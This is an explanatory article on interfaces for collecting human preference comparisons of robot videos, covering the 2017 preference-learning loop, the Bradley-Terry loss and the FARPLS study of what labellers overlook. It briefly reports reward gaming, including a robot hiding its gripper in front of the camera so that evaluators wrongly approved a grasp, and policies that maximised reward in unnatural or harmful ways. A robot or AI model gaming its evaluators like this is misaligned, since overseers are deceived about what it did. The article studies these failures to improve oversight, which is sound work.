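# Interfaces for collecting human preferences over robot behaviour

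## How robots learn from people comparing videos

Preference learning trains a robot using people's judgements of its behaviour. A person, the labeller, watches two recordings of the robot attempting a task and says which is better. A computer then fits a scoring function that matches many such answers as closely as possible, and the robot practises until it scores well. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Labellers answer through an interface, usually a web page with two videos and a few buttons, and its design affects what the robot learns.

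Each recording is a trajectory, meaning one run of the task. The computer stores it as a series of states (joint positions, speeds and the locations of nearby objects), and the labeller usually sees it as a video. The robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action.

### Why people compare instead of writing the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward as a formula over things the computer can measure. This is easy for some tasks, but for others it isn't clear what the formula would be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. An engineer can write a rough formula, but the robot will then maximise that formula even where it differs from what the engineer wanted.

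OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares a handwritten reward with one learned from people's comparisons for training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The handwritten reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that includes the robot's height, its backward drift and a term for joint effort, with weights of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1. It took two hours to work out, and the researchers thought the resulting flip was a lot less elegant than the one they got from comparisons.

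Language models can now write and revise reward code, and they often beat human engineers on benchmark scores, but the gap between the score and the intention remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems, partly on a set of simulated humanoid tasks that come with hand-designed rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two simple behaviours by hand. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place earned about as much. (There were only two raters, both of them authors, but few people would call hopping backwards a walk.)

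People can recognise a good walk or a good backflip without being able to specify one, so they need a way to report their judgements. They could demonstrate the movement, but this is hard when the robot's body is very unlike their own. Rating all of the robot's practice as it happens would take too long, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Labellers could score a sample of clips out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

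In a test on simulated robots with computer-generated labels, a model that learned from which of two clips was preferred did much better than one that learned from the clips' total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better, so the advantage of comparisons may depend on the task.

### The loop

The 2017 system is the template for most of what came later. It works like this:

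1. The current policy runs, and the computer records its trajectories. At the start the policy is random, so the first clips show aimless movement. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage.
2. The system picks two short segments and shows them to the labeller. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, ran three reward models on each pair, and kept the pairs on which the three disagreed most.
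3. The labeller answers, and the database gains a row with the two segments and the answer.
4. The computer fits a reward model to all the answers so far. The model is a neural network that takes what the robot observes and does at one moment and returns a number.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.
6. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the loop begins again. Questions arrive less often as training goes on.

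These steps overlap in practice: the policy keeps practising while the labeller is still answering.

The repetition in step 6 matters a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, performance was poor. The reward model had been trained only on the policy's early behaviour, and the policy soon began to behave in ways that nobody had judged. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. The labeller therefore has to keep comparing videos as the behaviour changes.

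### From answers to a reward

Steps 3 and 4 need a rule that connects "the left one was better" to a number. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output when the robot observes $o_t$ and does $a_t$ at time $t$. The modelled return of trajectory $A$ is the sum over its length:

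$$\hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)$$

The model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers the video with the higher return depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 50 per cent when the returns are equal and rises towards 100 per cent as the gap grows. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

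Fitting the reward model means adjusting $\hat r$ until these probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. Each answer is stored as two weights, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, which add up to 1, and the loss adds up over every pair in the database:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Suppose the current reward model gives trajectory $A$ a return of 2 and trajectory $B$ a return of 1. Then

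$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} \approx 0.73$$

and $\hat P(B \succ A) \approx 0.27$. What happens next depends on the answer.

| Labeller's answer | Weights ($\mu_A$, $\mu_B$) | Loss | Effect of training on the gap between the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ is better | 1, 0 | $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ | widens it, with strength 0.27 |
| $B$ is better | 0, 1 | $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ | narrows it, with strength 0.73 |
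| Equally good | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | narrows it, with strength 0.23 |

The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. The slope is almost three times as steep for an answer that contradicts the model as for one that confirms it. This helps correct the model when the answer is right, but it also gives more weight to a mistake, such as pressing the wrong key. The problem gets worse as the gap grows, and if the returns differed by 10, one mistake would produce a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer from falling below 5 per cent and caps the loss on any one pair at about 3.

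Each label applies to a whole clip, which matters for interface design because the label doesn't show which moment earned the reward. Many different sequences of moment-by-moment rewards add up to the same returns of 2 and 1. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of preference learning to this ambiguity. Its method keeps the same formula and loss but fits advantages (scores for how good an action is relative to the alternatives in the same situation). It then trains the policy on whole segments, so it doesn't rely on the score of any single step.

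The formula also treats all labelling errors as random. The recorded comparison is the same whether a labeller missed a collision or saw it and didn't mind. If many labellers overlook the same thing, more data will not average out the mistake.

### The plain interface

The 2017 interface played two clips of one to two seconds side by side, and the labeller chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The system stored a tie with equal weight on both clips and discarded "can't tell" answers. The arrow keys worked as shortcuts. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

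The contractors also had written instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judge only what they saw in it, and follow a short rule for each robot. For the one-legged hopper, moving to the right came first and height broke ties. The contractors were therefore partly applying someone else's criteria. This clearly helped on one task. The rule for the four-legged "ant" was to prefer a robot that stood upright, and the human answers trained it significantly better than computer-generated answers based on the task's true reward.

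The researchers used the shortest clips for which answering time grew in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per second of video, and comparing single frames was much less useful.

A person gave 700 answers for each of the simulated robot tasks, which mostly involved moving forward or balancing. These answers usually worked only slightly worse than the same number of computer-generated ones, though on some tasks they were half as efficient. The comparison is loose, because each human result comes from a single training run and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the tasks. The backflip needed about 900 answers, which the researchers gave themselves in under an hour. The simulated robot gained about 70 hours of experience during the same training.

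*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, reports that later methods kept the pairwise question even where a learned or simulated judge replaced the person. Where people still answer, the interface has hardly changed. Taranovic and colleagues showed ten labellers two videos side by side, with play, pause and stop controls and a progress count at the top. Each person judged 50 pairs from a simulated button-pressing task and 50 from a simulated door-opening task.

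In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected between 239 and 325 pairs of videos of a real robot arm for each task, such as folding shorts or setting a table. They also showed the videos side by side, but asked for a separate answer on each of several qualities, such as speed or smoothness. People may need to answer far fewer questions when the method labels most pairs itself. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two real-arm tasks with five and ten human labels, plus thousands of pairs labelled by the method.

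These few tools handle ties differently, which changes what their data mean. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as evidence that the two clips were equally good. Torne and colleagues let labellers mark two runs as equivalent but then discarded the label. Taranovic and colleagues offered no tie option, so labellers who saw no difference had to pick one anyway, and the loss treated that arbitrary choice as a preference.

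### Where an interface can act

Most research on making preference learning more efficient has focused on algorithms that tolerate noisy answers or need fewer of them. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, argue that this neglects the labeller, who has to make sense of two complicated recordings before answering. Their tool, the Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System, modifies the plain interface by changing what the labeller sees, which pair comes next, and what the labeller learns about their own answers.

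The plain interface shows raw video, which leaves out some information. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, and evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Some quantities, such as force, don't appear on video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from their simulated tasks because a human supervisor couldn't see those forces. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgments of task success correlated well with the benchmark score on simple tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on simulated care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the task's own reward but at one point pressed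 on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The computer usually decides the order of questions. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that people can neither choose what to compare nor see the range of behaviour they are choosing from. Christiano and colleagues asked about pairs on which their models disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. A better rule can help even with few questions. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, asked 25 people six questions per task under each of three selection methods, and the method affected both the accuracy of the learned reward and how demanding people found the work.

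The instructions given to the 2017 labellers mention no repeated pairs and no feedback on how consistently they were judging. The only allowance for unreliable answers was the fixed 10 per cent in the formula, which stayed the same however careful or bored a labeller was and however long they had been working. An interface can instead measure a person's reliability while they work, for instance by showing an earlier pair again, and tell them the result.

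## What people miss when they compare robot trajectories

Before designing FARPLS, Lyu and colleagues built a copy of the plain two-video page, had 12 people label with it, and asked them how they had decided.

### The study of 12 labellers

In the simulated task, a robot arm picks up one of six cans from a table and puts it in one of four bins on a second table. The researchers grouped the recorded trajectories by similarity and took nine representative ones. Nine trajectories make 36 possible pairs, and each participant judged 36 pairs in random order. This took 6 to 22 minutes, with an average of 15.4, or about 26 seconds per pair.

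Each participant then watched a recording of their own screen and said what they had been thinking as they compared the videos, a method called retrospective think-aloud. Interviewers then asked what difficulties they had met, why they preferred one video, what would get harder with more pairs, and what they wanted from a labelling tool. The interviewers asked for any further reasons before showing a list from earlier research, which included metrics that engineers use to evaluate robot arms.

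Two researchers separately coded the transcripts, attaching a short label to each relevant remark so that similar remarks from different people could be grouped. They arrived at 22 codes under three themes: what labellers care about, what they find difficult and what they need. The team then merged and split these until it agreed on 9 codes and 19 subcodes. Lyu and colleagues don't report how closely the two coders matched before then.

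Six women and six men took part, all aged between 19 and 28. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their familiarity with robotics at 1.9 on average. Their age may not matter much for what they like. Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements*, asked 930 people online to choose between videos of robot-arm movements. Most preferences held across age, gender, location, education and experience with robots, with only slight age and gender differences over speed. But each pair of videos differed in a single property, such as smooth or nervous movement, so there was little to overlook. Older people or working robot operators might still notice different things in a more complicated video. With only 12 participants, the number who reported each difficulty is at best a rough guide to how common it is.

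### What people said they looked for

Lyu and colleagues sorted the answers into criteria (broad standards such as safety) and features (measurable properties of a trajectory that inform those standards).

| Criterion | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision | Contacts between objects that matter |
| Safety | Distance | How close the can comes to a table edge, or how high it rises above the table |
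| Safety | Contact force | How hard things press on each other |
| Efficiency | Speed | How fast the arm or the can moves |
| Efficiency | Path length | How far it travels |
| Efficiency | Time | How long the whole task and its stages take |
| Efficiency | Power usage | Total power consumption |
| Task quality | Speed smoothness | How much the speed changes along the way |
| Task quality | Trajectory smoothness | How smooth the path is |
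| Task quality | Orientation | The angle between the gripper and the can |
| Task quality | Grasp position | Where the gripper holds the can |

Most participants ranked their criteria, and all 12 of them put either safety or efficiency first. Fewer recognised task quality as a criterion, but participants often mentioned features of it while talking through their own recordings. Six mentioned smoothness, five the can's orientation and five how the gripper approached it. One (P06) thought it better for the can to lie flat. So the criteria participants gave when asked directly were narrower than what they mentioned while reviewing their choices.

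Four participants said they would not use some of the specialist metrics because they found them hard to interpret or unimportant. P01 ignored the arm and its tilt, and cared more about whether the object was safe and whether the robot finished in an acceptable time. Lyu and colleagues therefore built the list of features from what participants had mentioned rather than from the engineering literature. Non-experts can understand these features more easily, but the list may leave out things that only a specialist would know to look for.

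It also comes from one simulated task. The participants expected to use similar criteria for other robot-arm jobs, in a different order of importance, but that may be optimistic. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at several institutions run pairs of policies on real robot arms, score each attempt for partial success, say which policy they preferred and write down why. In 11 per cent of comparisons, the preference didn't agree with the scores. Some of the written reasons, such as sluggish movement, fit the table, but others fit it badly. One evaluator preferred the policy that succeeded on its first try, and another marked down a robot that kept grabbing at a cup it had already put down.

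None of the eleven features counts failed attempts, or records whether the robot completed the task at all. (The dataset that Lyu and colleagues went on to build held only successful runs, so success couldn't separate one from another.)

### Forming criteria without knowing the range

Eight of the 12 participants knew too little about the robot's abilities to settle on criteria that would cover every new video. P05 first decided that the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't grab the can afterwards. Then he saw the robot knock a can down and grab it anyway, and changed the priority he gave to collisions. The change was reasonable, but any answers he gave before it followed the old rule. A reward model fitted to all his answers would treat them as evidence of a single preference.

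Four participants had trouble judging the size of differences between trajectories, often differences in path length. They didn't know the usual range of path lengths for the gripper or the can, so they couldn't tell whether a longer path was unusually long, and therefore how much weight to give efficiency.

People who judge text have the same problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine experienced developers graded the output of language models, and five of them added criteria or reinterpreted old ones as they saw more examples. Two began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Tools that check labellers by repeating questions can miss this, because a person can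 consistently apply a rule they no longer believe in.

According to that study, another hour or two of grading would probably not have settled the criteria, because people were adjusting them to the outputs they saw. In preference learning, the robot's behaviour keeps changing during training, so labellers may keep revising their criteria well after the first few dozen pairs.

### Overlooking details

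Six participants found some details about the robot hard to work out. P03 couldn't judge power usage without knowing which joints consume more power. Six had trouble seeing details in the video or said the video didn't show them. The think-aloud showed that P07 had missed a minor collision between the can and the table.

Missed collisions can bias the estimated returns as well as add noise. Suppose that in the faster of two trajectories, the can hits the table. Of the labellers who notice the collision, 95 per cent choose the slower run, while 80 per cent of those who miss it choose the faster one. The Bradley-Terry model uses the overall split to estimate the difference between the two returns as the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares.

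| Labellers who notice the collision | Labellers who choose the safer run | Fitted gap in favour of the safer run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 42.5% | −0.30 |

When half the labellers miss a collision in one of two runs, the runs receive almost equal rewards. When fewer than 40 per cent notice it, the run with the collision receives the higher reward.

Two robot trajectories can be hard to compare because they are close in value, or because the difference between them is hard to detect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses the general problem and shows that when attention varies, the standard model can recover misleading rankings, and that the answers alone generally can't separate what people value from what they attended to. If labellers split almost evenly on a pair of robot videos, they might not care about the difference, or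 many of them might not have seen it.

### Losing focus

Three participants found the work boring and mentally exhausting, even though they had judged only 36 pairs. P04 called it "incredibly tedious". Three people wanted information such as their progress, the quality of their labels and whether the robot was improving, none of which the interface showed. Many kept asking how many pairs were left.

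Real labelling jobs are much longer. At 26 seconds per pair, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot task would take about five hours. People could judge their very short clips quickly, but a clip that short is unlikely to show an arm reaching for a can, lifting it and putting it down.

### What 21 people overlooked

Lyu and colleagues examined overlooked features again in their later 42-person study of the finished tool, in which 21 people used a plain interface. After the session, the interviewers explained the eleven features and recorded which ones each person said they had noticed.

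Eighteen of the 21 people overlooked power usage and 14 overlooked contact force. Orientation came next with eight, then speed, speed smoothness and grasp position with seven each, path length and time with six each, and distance and trajectory smoothness with two each. Nobody overlooked collisions. On average, each person missed between three and four of the 11 features.

Power usage and contact force are at the top because the video doesn't show them. The interface has to supply this information some other way. Participants in the first study said they would take both into account if they had the information. Force can matter a great deal, as it did for the simulated care robot.

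Oddly, three people said they had noticed power usage, and seven said they had noticed contact force. They may have guessed from something visible, such as a hard landing, or meant only that they had thought about the feature.

The other nine features are visible, at least in principle, but each person missed about two of them. A better view might help. Everyone in the first study preferred the front camera, but a single angle hides some things. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of a robot driving past a person in virtual reality, on a screen from above, and on a screen from the person's viewpoint. The consistency of people's preferences differed significantly between the displays, as did the robot's behaviour after training on them. People also felt more confident in their judgments in virtual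 reality than with either video.

The zero for collisions means only that all 21 people knew to look for them. P07 still missed a contact with the table, and a count of this kind would not include that.

Overlooking a feature also does no harm if the labeller wouldn't have cared about it. FARPLS users, who had all eleven features available, tended to give some of them low priority. But one said he would compare power usage if collisions and smoothness didn't settle which video was better. So missing a minor feature probably matters most when the main criteria don't decide between two trajectories.

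People who miss details don't seem to know it. The 21 users of the plain interface rated the statement that they might have overlooked important details at 4.0 on average, the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

### How far to trust people's own accounts

Both sets of findings rest on people describing afterwards what they had paid attention to, a method that has some support. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) cites an eye-tracking check by Guan and colleagues, in which 88 per cent of the screen elements people mentioned afterwards matched what they had looked at, 9 per cent were misstatements and 3 per cent were fabrications. Replaying a recording, as Lyu and colleagues did, also tends to help people say more.

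People's reports of their reasoning are less reliable than their reports of what they looked at. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem, including anagrams and mental addition, and asked for their thoughts immediately after each one. They found "substantial forgetting or fabrication in all tasks". Lyu and colleagues' participants had to judge all 36 pairs before reporting their reasoning. Asking people to talk while they work can also change their performance. In Russo, Johnson and Stephens's experiments, it made students better at choosing between gambles and worse at adding.

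A participant's report that they looked at the can's orientation deserves more trust than their explanation of why it decided their choice. Participants can't report a collision they never saw, so interviews will tend to undercount missed events. The screen recordings show what was in front of each person but not where they were looking. Eye tracking would help, and response times might too. In a case study of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that gaze and response times both gave information, missing from the answers themselves, about how much two options differed.

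## Highlighting unusual features and key moments

Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS to automatically measure details that people overlook and show the results next to the videos. It keeps the two side-by-side clips and adds charts that compare a trajectory with the rest of the dataset, and buttons that replay moments such as a collision. The charts and buttons depend on the simulator's log, which records the state of the scene 20 times a second.

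### From the log to feature values

The trajectories began as recordings in robomimic, a public collection of robot-arm runs in which the arm moves a single can. Lyu and colleagues put five more cans on the table at random positions, replayed the recorded actions, and kept the runs that still succeeded. They also dropped runs in which the gripper went past the edges of the tables, and human demonstrations longer than eight seconds. That left 636 trajectories, 416 from human operators and 220 from machine-generated data. The original operators had only one can in front of them, so knocks against the other five probably come from the replay rather than from careless operation.

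Software then turns each log into feature values. For a trajectory of $s$ steps, five of the formulas are:

| Feature | Value for one trajectory | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $\max_t c(t)$ | $c(t)$ is the number of contacts at step $t$, ignoring those between the fingers and the target can |
| Distance to a table edge | $\min_t \min_e d_e(t)$ | $d_e(t)$ is the can's distance from edge $e$, for each of the four edges |
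| Power usage | $\sum_t \sum_j \lvert q_j(t) \rvert$ | $q_j(t)$ is the rotation of joint $j$ |
| Speed smoothness | $\frac{1}{s}\sum_t \lVert a(t) \rVert$ | $a(t)$ is the gripper's acceleration, in both movement and rotation |
| Trajectory smoothness | $\frac{1}{s}\sum_t \arccos \frac{x(t)\cdot x(t+1)}{\lvert x(t)\rvert \lvert x(t+1)\rvert}$ | $x(t)$ is the gripper's displacement during step $t$ |

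Despite their names, both smoothness features are large when the motion is rough. The last one is the average angle the gripper turns between steps, which is 0 for a straight path and about 0.016 radians for a 100-step path with a single right-angle turn.

The power formula is only a proxy. It weights all joints equally and ignores load, so an arm would get the same score for a movement whether it held a full can or nothing.

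The paper defines some of these features in two ways. The table follows the appendix, but the main text describes the collision feature as the number of contacts and the two smoothness features as sums over the whole run rather than averages. If the can brushes against three others one after another, the collision feature is 3 by the main text's definition and 1 by the appendix's. If a robot follows the same path at half the speed, it takes twice as many steps. Its total turning stays the same but its average turn halves, so the average makes it look twice as smooth. If the gripper also shakes slightly at every step, the total grows with each extra step, so the sum makes a long run look rough.

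This problem occurs in robomimic data. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested several published measures on the human recordings of the same can task. One of them, spectral arc length, measures how jagged a movement's speed profile is and grows with the length of the recording. It separated better from worse operators with a score of 0.952, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but recording length alone scored 0.957. Dividing spectral arc length by recording length reduced its score to 0.582. Mean jerk, the average rate of change of acceleration, is closer to the FARPLS formula. It scored only 0.584 over all the runs but 0.896 among 40 runs of similar length, only seven of which came from the worse operators. Per-step averages therefore look like the better choice, preferably compared among runs of similar duration, and the eight-second limit helps keep durations similar.

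*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) averages jerk using the root mean square, which gives a few violent jolts more weight than a constant mild wobble. People watching a video might well do the same.

### Choosing the outlying feature

There isn't room on the screen for every feature, so FARPLS shows one for each trajectory. It converts each feature value $x$ into a z-score, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that feature across the dataset:

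$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The outlying feature is the one with the largest $\lvert z \rvert$. The interface plots its distribution as a density chart, a smoothed histogram whose height shows how common each value is. A green band covers half a standard deviation on each side of the mean. A red line marks the outlying value, and a blue line marks the other trajectory's value.

Suppose the dataset and a pair of trajectories have these (invented) values, with z-scores in brackets:

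| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest approach to an edge (cm) | 12 | 4 | 11 (−0.25) | 3 (−2.25) |
| Total joint rotation (radians) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,180 (+1.8) | 1,030 (+0.3) |
| Average turn per step (radians) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 (−1.0) | 0.26 (+1.2) |

The outlying feature for A is joint rotation. Its chart has a green band from 950 to 1,050, a red line at 1,180 for A and a blue line at 1,030 for B. The outlying feature for B is distance to the edge. Its chart has a band from 10 to 14 cm, a red line at 3 cm for B and a blue line at 11 cm for A. The labeller learns that A moved its joints unusually far and that B carried the can unusually close to the edge.

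The interface draws no chart for the third feature, although the two trajectories differ most on it, by 2.2 standard deviations against 2.0 for edge distance and 1.5 for joint rotation. The labeller has to choose between A and B, but the rule compares each of them with the dataset. If both had come within 3 cm of the edge, and that was the outlying feature for both, the interface would draw a single chart with two red lines in the same place. The labeller would see that both runs were risky but would get no help choosing between them. Picking the feature with the largest gap between the two trajectories would fix this, but would sometimes highlight a difference between two ordinary values.

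### Problems with the z-score

Some feature always has the largest z-score, even when nothing about the trajectory is unusual. If the eleven features were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be more than 1.87 standard deviations from the mean in half of all trajectories. At least one feature would be more than two standard deviations out in 40 per cent of trajectories, although any particular feature would be that far out less than 5 per cent of the time. The real features are correlated, since longer paths tend to take more time, so the true figures are probably a bit lower. The green band would hold only about 38 per cent of normally distributed values, so a red line outside it is only weak evidence that a feature is unusual.

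The z-score also depends on which other trajectories are in the pool. If the standard deviation for edge distance in the example were 8 cm, B's z-score would shrink to about −1.1 and its chart would switch to the average turn. The FARPLS pool has no failures or very slow runs, and the user study used only 30 trajectories, which Lyu and colleagues sampled to have feature distributions similar to the full set. In the training loop of Christiano and colleagues, the pool would change as the robot improved, so the same video could appear with a different chart a day later.

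The cans also start in different places, so a long path may only mean that the can was far away. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of over 13,000 runs on real robot arms, compares completion times only between runs of the same task that started in the same region. FARPLS could do the same for path length and time.

Z-scores work badly for counts in which most values are zero. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs have no collisions and ten have one each. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so a run with a collision scores 3.0 and will probably get a collision chart. Now suppose one of those ten runs has 20 collisions. The mean rises to 0.29 and the standard deviation to 2.0, so a run with one collision scores about 0.35 and its chart will almost certainly show something else. Percentiles avoid this problem, because a run with one collision is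 worse than 90 per cent of the pool in both cases.

Finally, how unusual a feature is may not reflect how important it is. If every robot in the pool scrapes the can along the table, the interface treats scraping as normal and never charts it. A large deviation in smoothness, meanwhile, may not matter for the task. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to rate 105 simulated runs of seven tasks. When the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, the highest-rated successful runs tended to be longer and jerkier than the others, because raters valued precise alignment with the hole, though this finding is based on only nine runs. When the robot had to close a drawer, raters did judge it on smoothness.

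Genua and colleagues have a rule that avoids some of these problems. Their software, SPECTRA, takes 30 successful simulated demonstrations and measures how much the relative positions of the objects vary at each stage of the task. Where the demonstrations hardly vary, it treats the position as constrained. Where they vary a lot, as with the orientation of a ball, it ignores the deviation completely. For the constrained directions it computes a z-score, but the penalty is

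$$\max(\lvert z \rvert - z_0,\ 0)$$

where $z_0$ is the 95th percentile of $\lvert z \rvert$ in the demonstrations. A run that stays within the tolerance has no penalty at all, so an interface built on this rule could leave the chart out when there was nothing to show. Among the 81 successful runs, SPECTRA's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the average human rating, compared with 0.42 for short paths and 0.33 for low jerk.

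The drawback is that somebody has to supply good demonstrations first, and people often turn to preference learning because they don't have any. A good method would also count as a deviation if none of the demonstrations used it. SPECTRA covers only rigid objects and tasks simple enough to script.

### Keyframes

A chart gives a number for the whole trajectory but doesn't show where in the video to look. For that, FARPLS uses keyframes, which it takes from the same log. Only three of the eleven features have them:

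| Feature | Moment | Best camera |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Each contact | "Agent view", another of the simulator's cameras |
| Distance | The can's highest point above the table | Front |
| Distance | The can's nearest approach to a table edge | Overhead |
| Time | The gripper picks up the can | Agent view |
| Time | The gripper releases the can | Agent view |

The main videos use the front camera. It's hard to judge from the front how close a can is to the edge, but the overhead view makes this obvious.

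Each keyframe has a button. Hovering over it shows a preview with an annotated thumbnail and the start and stop times, and clicking it plays that stretch of video in a loop. Each collision belongs to one video, so the collision buttons sit underneath, with labels such as "Collision 1" and "Collision 2", and clicking one loops that video alone. A labeller who had missed a light contact would still see that there was something to check.

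Every successful run has a pick-up, a release and a highest point, so the buttons for these moments control both videos. The preview shows the chosen moment from each video side by side, and clicking the button loops both clips. This helps because the robots rarely reach the same stage at the same time. If one arm grasps the can after two seconds and the other after three and a half, playing both videos from the start never shows the two grasps together. Lyu and colleagues give the example of comparing the heights from which the two robots drop the can.

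Features such as average speed and path length have no keyframes because they describe the whole run. But for contact force, orientation and grasp position, FARPLS records the most extreme value in the trajectory, which occurs at a specific step, so it could offer a keyframe button for each. The button for contact force would help most, since the video doesn't show force.

The charts and keyframes also come from separate rules, so they don't always match. In the worked example, A's chart would flag joint rotation, but there would be no button to show the labeller what that looked like. SPECTRA computes a penalty for every frame and uses those penalties to produce both the charts and the keyframes. In one of Genua and colleagues' examples, the high-penalty frames show a gripper dragging a bin along as it lets go of a ball. Path length and jerk didn't reveal this, because the robot's own motion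 was normal.

### Getting the same information from a real robot

A simulator's log includes the position of every can and the force of every contact. A real robot's log covers mainly the robot itself, which is enough to calculate six of the eleven features: speed, time, the gripper's path length, joint rotation as a stand-in for power, and the two kinds of smoothness. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure smoothness on real arms from changes in joint velocity and acceleration.

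*ROSA* (2025) marks a keyframe wherever the arm almost stops or the gripper opens or closes, in both simulated and real experiments. This rule would find the pick-up and the release without any video analysis, but it would also mark a keyframe when the gripper closes on empty air.

Measuring edge distance, orientation and grasp position requires knowing where the can is. Genua and colleagues estimated the positions of objects from camera images with FoundationPose software, and scored runs on a real arm against demonstrations from simulation. Carefully planned runs of two tasks averaged 0.95 and 0.93 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of successful simulated runs. They designed the system to tolerate deviations of about 3 mm, because a stricter setting would have penalised differences as small as the camera's own error. This precision is easily enough to tell whether a can came within 3 cm of the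 table edge. The system also found that 13 of 360 human-controlled runs that had passed visual inspection ended with the object too far out of place to count as a success.

Collisions are much harder to detect. *Estimating Force Interactions of Deformable Linear Objects from their Shapes* (2026) notes that detecting contact from a robot's joint sensors can produce false positives, because the sensors are noisy and models of the arm's dynamics are inaccurate. *NoContactNoWorries* (2026), which estimates whether a robot's fingertips are touching something, combines images with depth and joint data over short periods because the visual signs of contact are often ambiguous and depend on the viewpoint. It detects contact at the fingertips, not between a held object and its surroundings, such as a can scraping the table.

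*KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) picks keyframes from ordinary video at peaks in optical flow, the amount of movement between one frame and the next. It then compares the boxes that an object detector draws around the gripper and the nearest object, and records a gain of contact if the boxes overlap more and their centres move closer together. With this evidence, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) detected failures in simulated runs 88 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent with the keyframe images alone. On real video, the rate rose only from 83 to 84 per cent. The method might also overlook the same events that people do, since a light knock hardly moves anything.

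Other researchers use a vision-language model to find the moments directly. *ARC* (2026) gives the model video from a camera on the robot's wrist, prompts it for a fixed number of timestamps at events such as first contact, lift-off and release, and instructs it not to space them evenly. In *EventVLA* (2026), the keyframes a model chose on four real two-armed tasks fell within 50 timesteps of the ones people had marked. Robots trained with the model's keyframes succeeded about as often as robots trained with human ones (78.8 and 77.7 per cent). But a labeller needs more precision than 50 timesteps. At the FARPLS frame rate, that would be two and a half seconds, almost a third of an eight-second clip, so a short loop could miss the event.

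Vision-language models may be less reliable for measuring quality. Genua and colleagues gave one, Qwen3-VL-32B, the same instructions as their human raters. Among successful runs, its scores had almost no correlation with the raters' scores (0.05).

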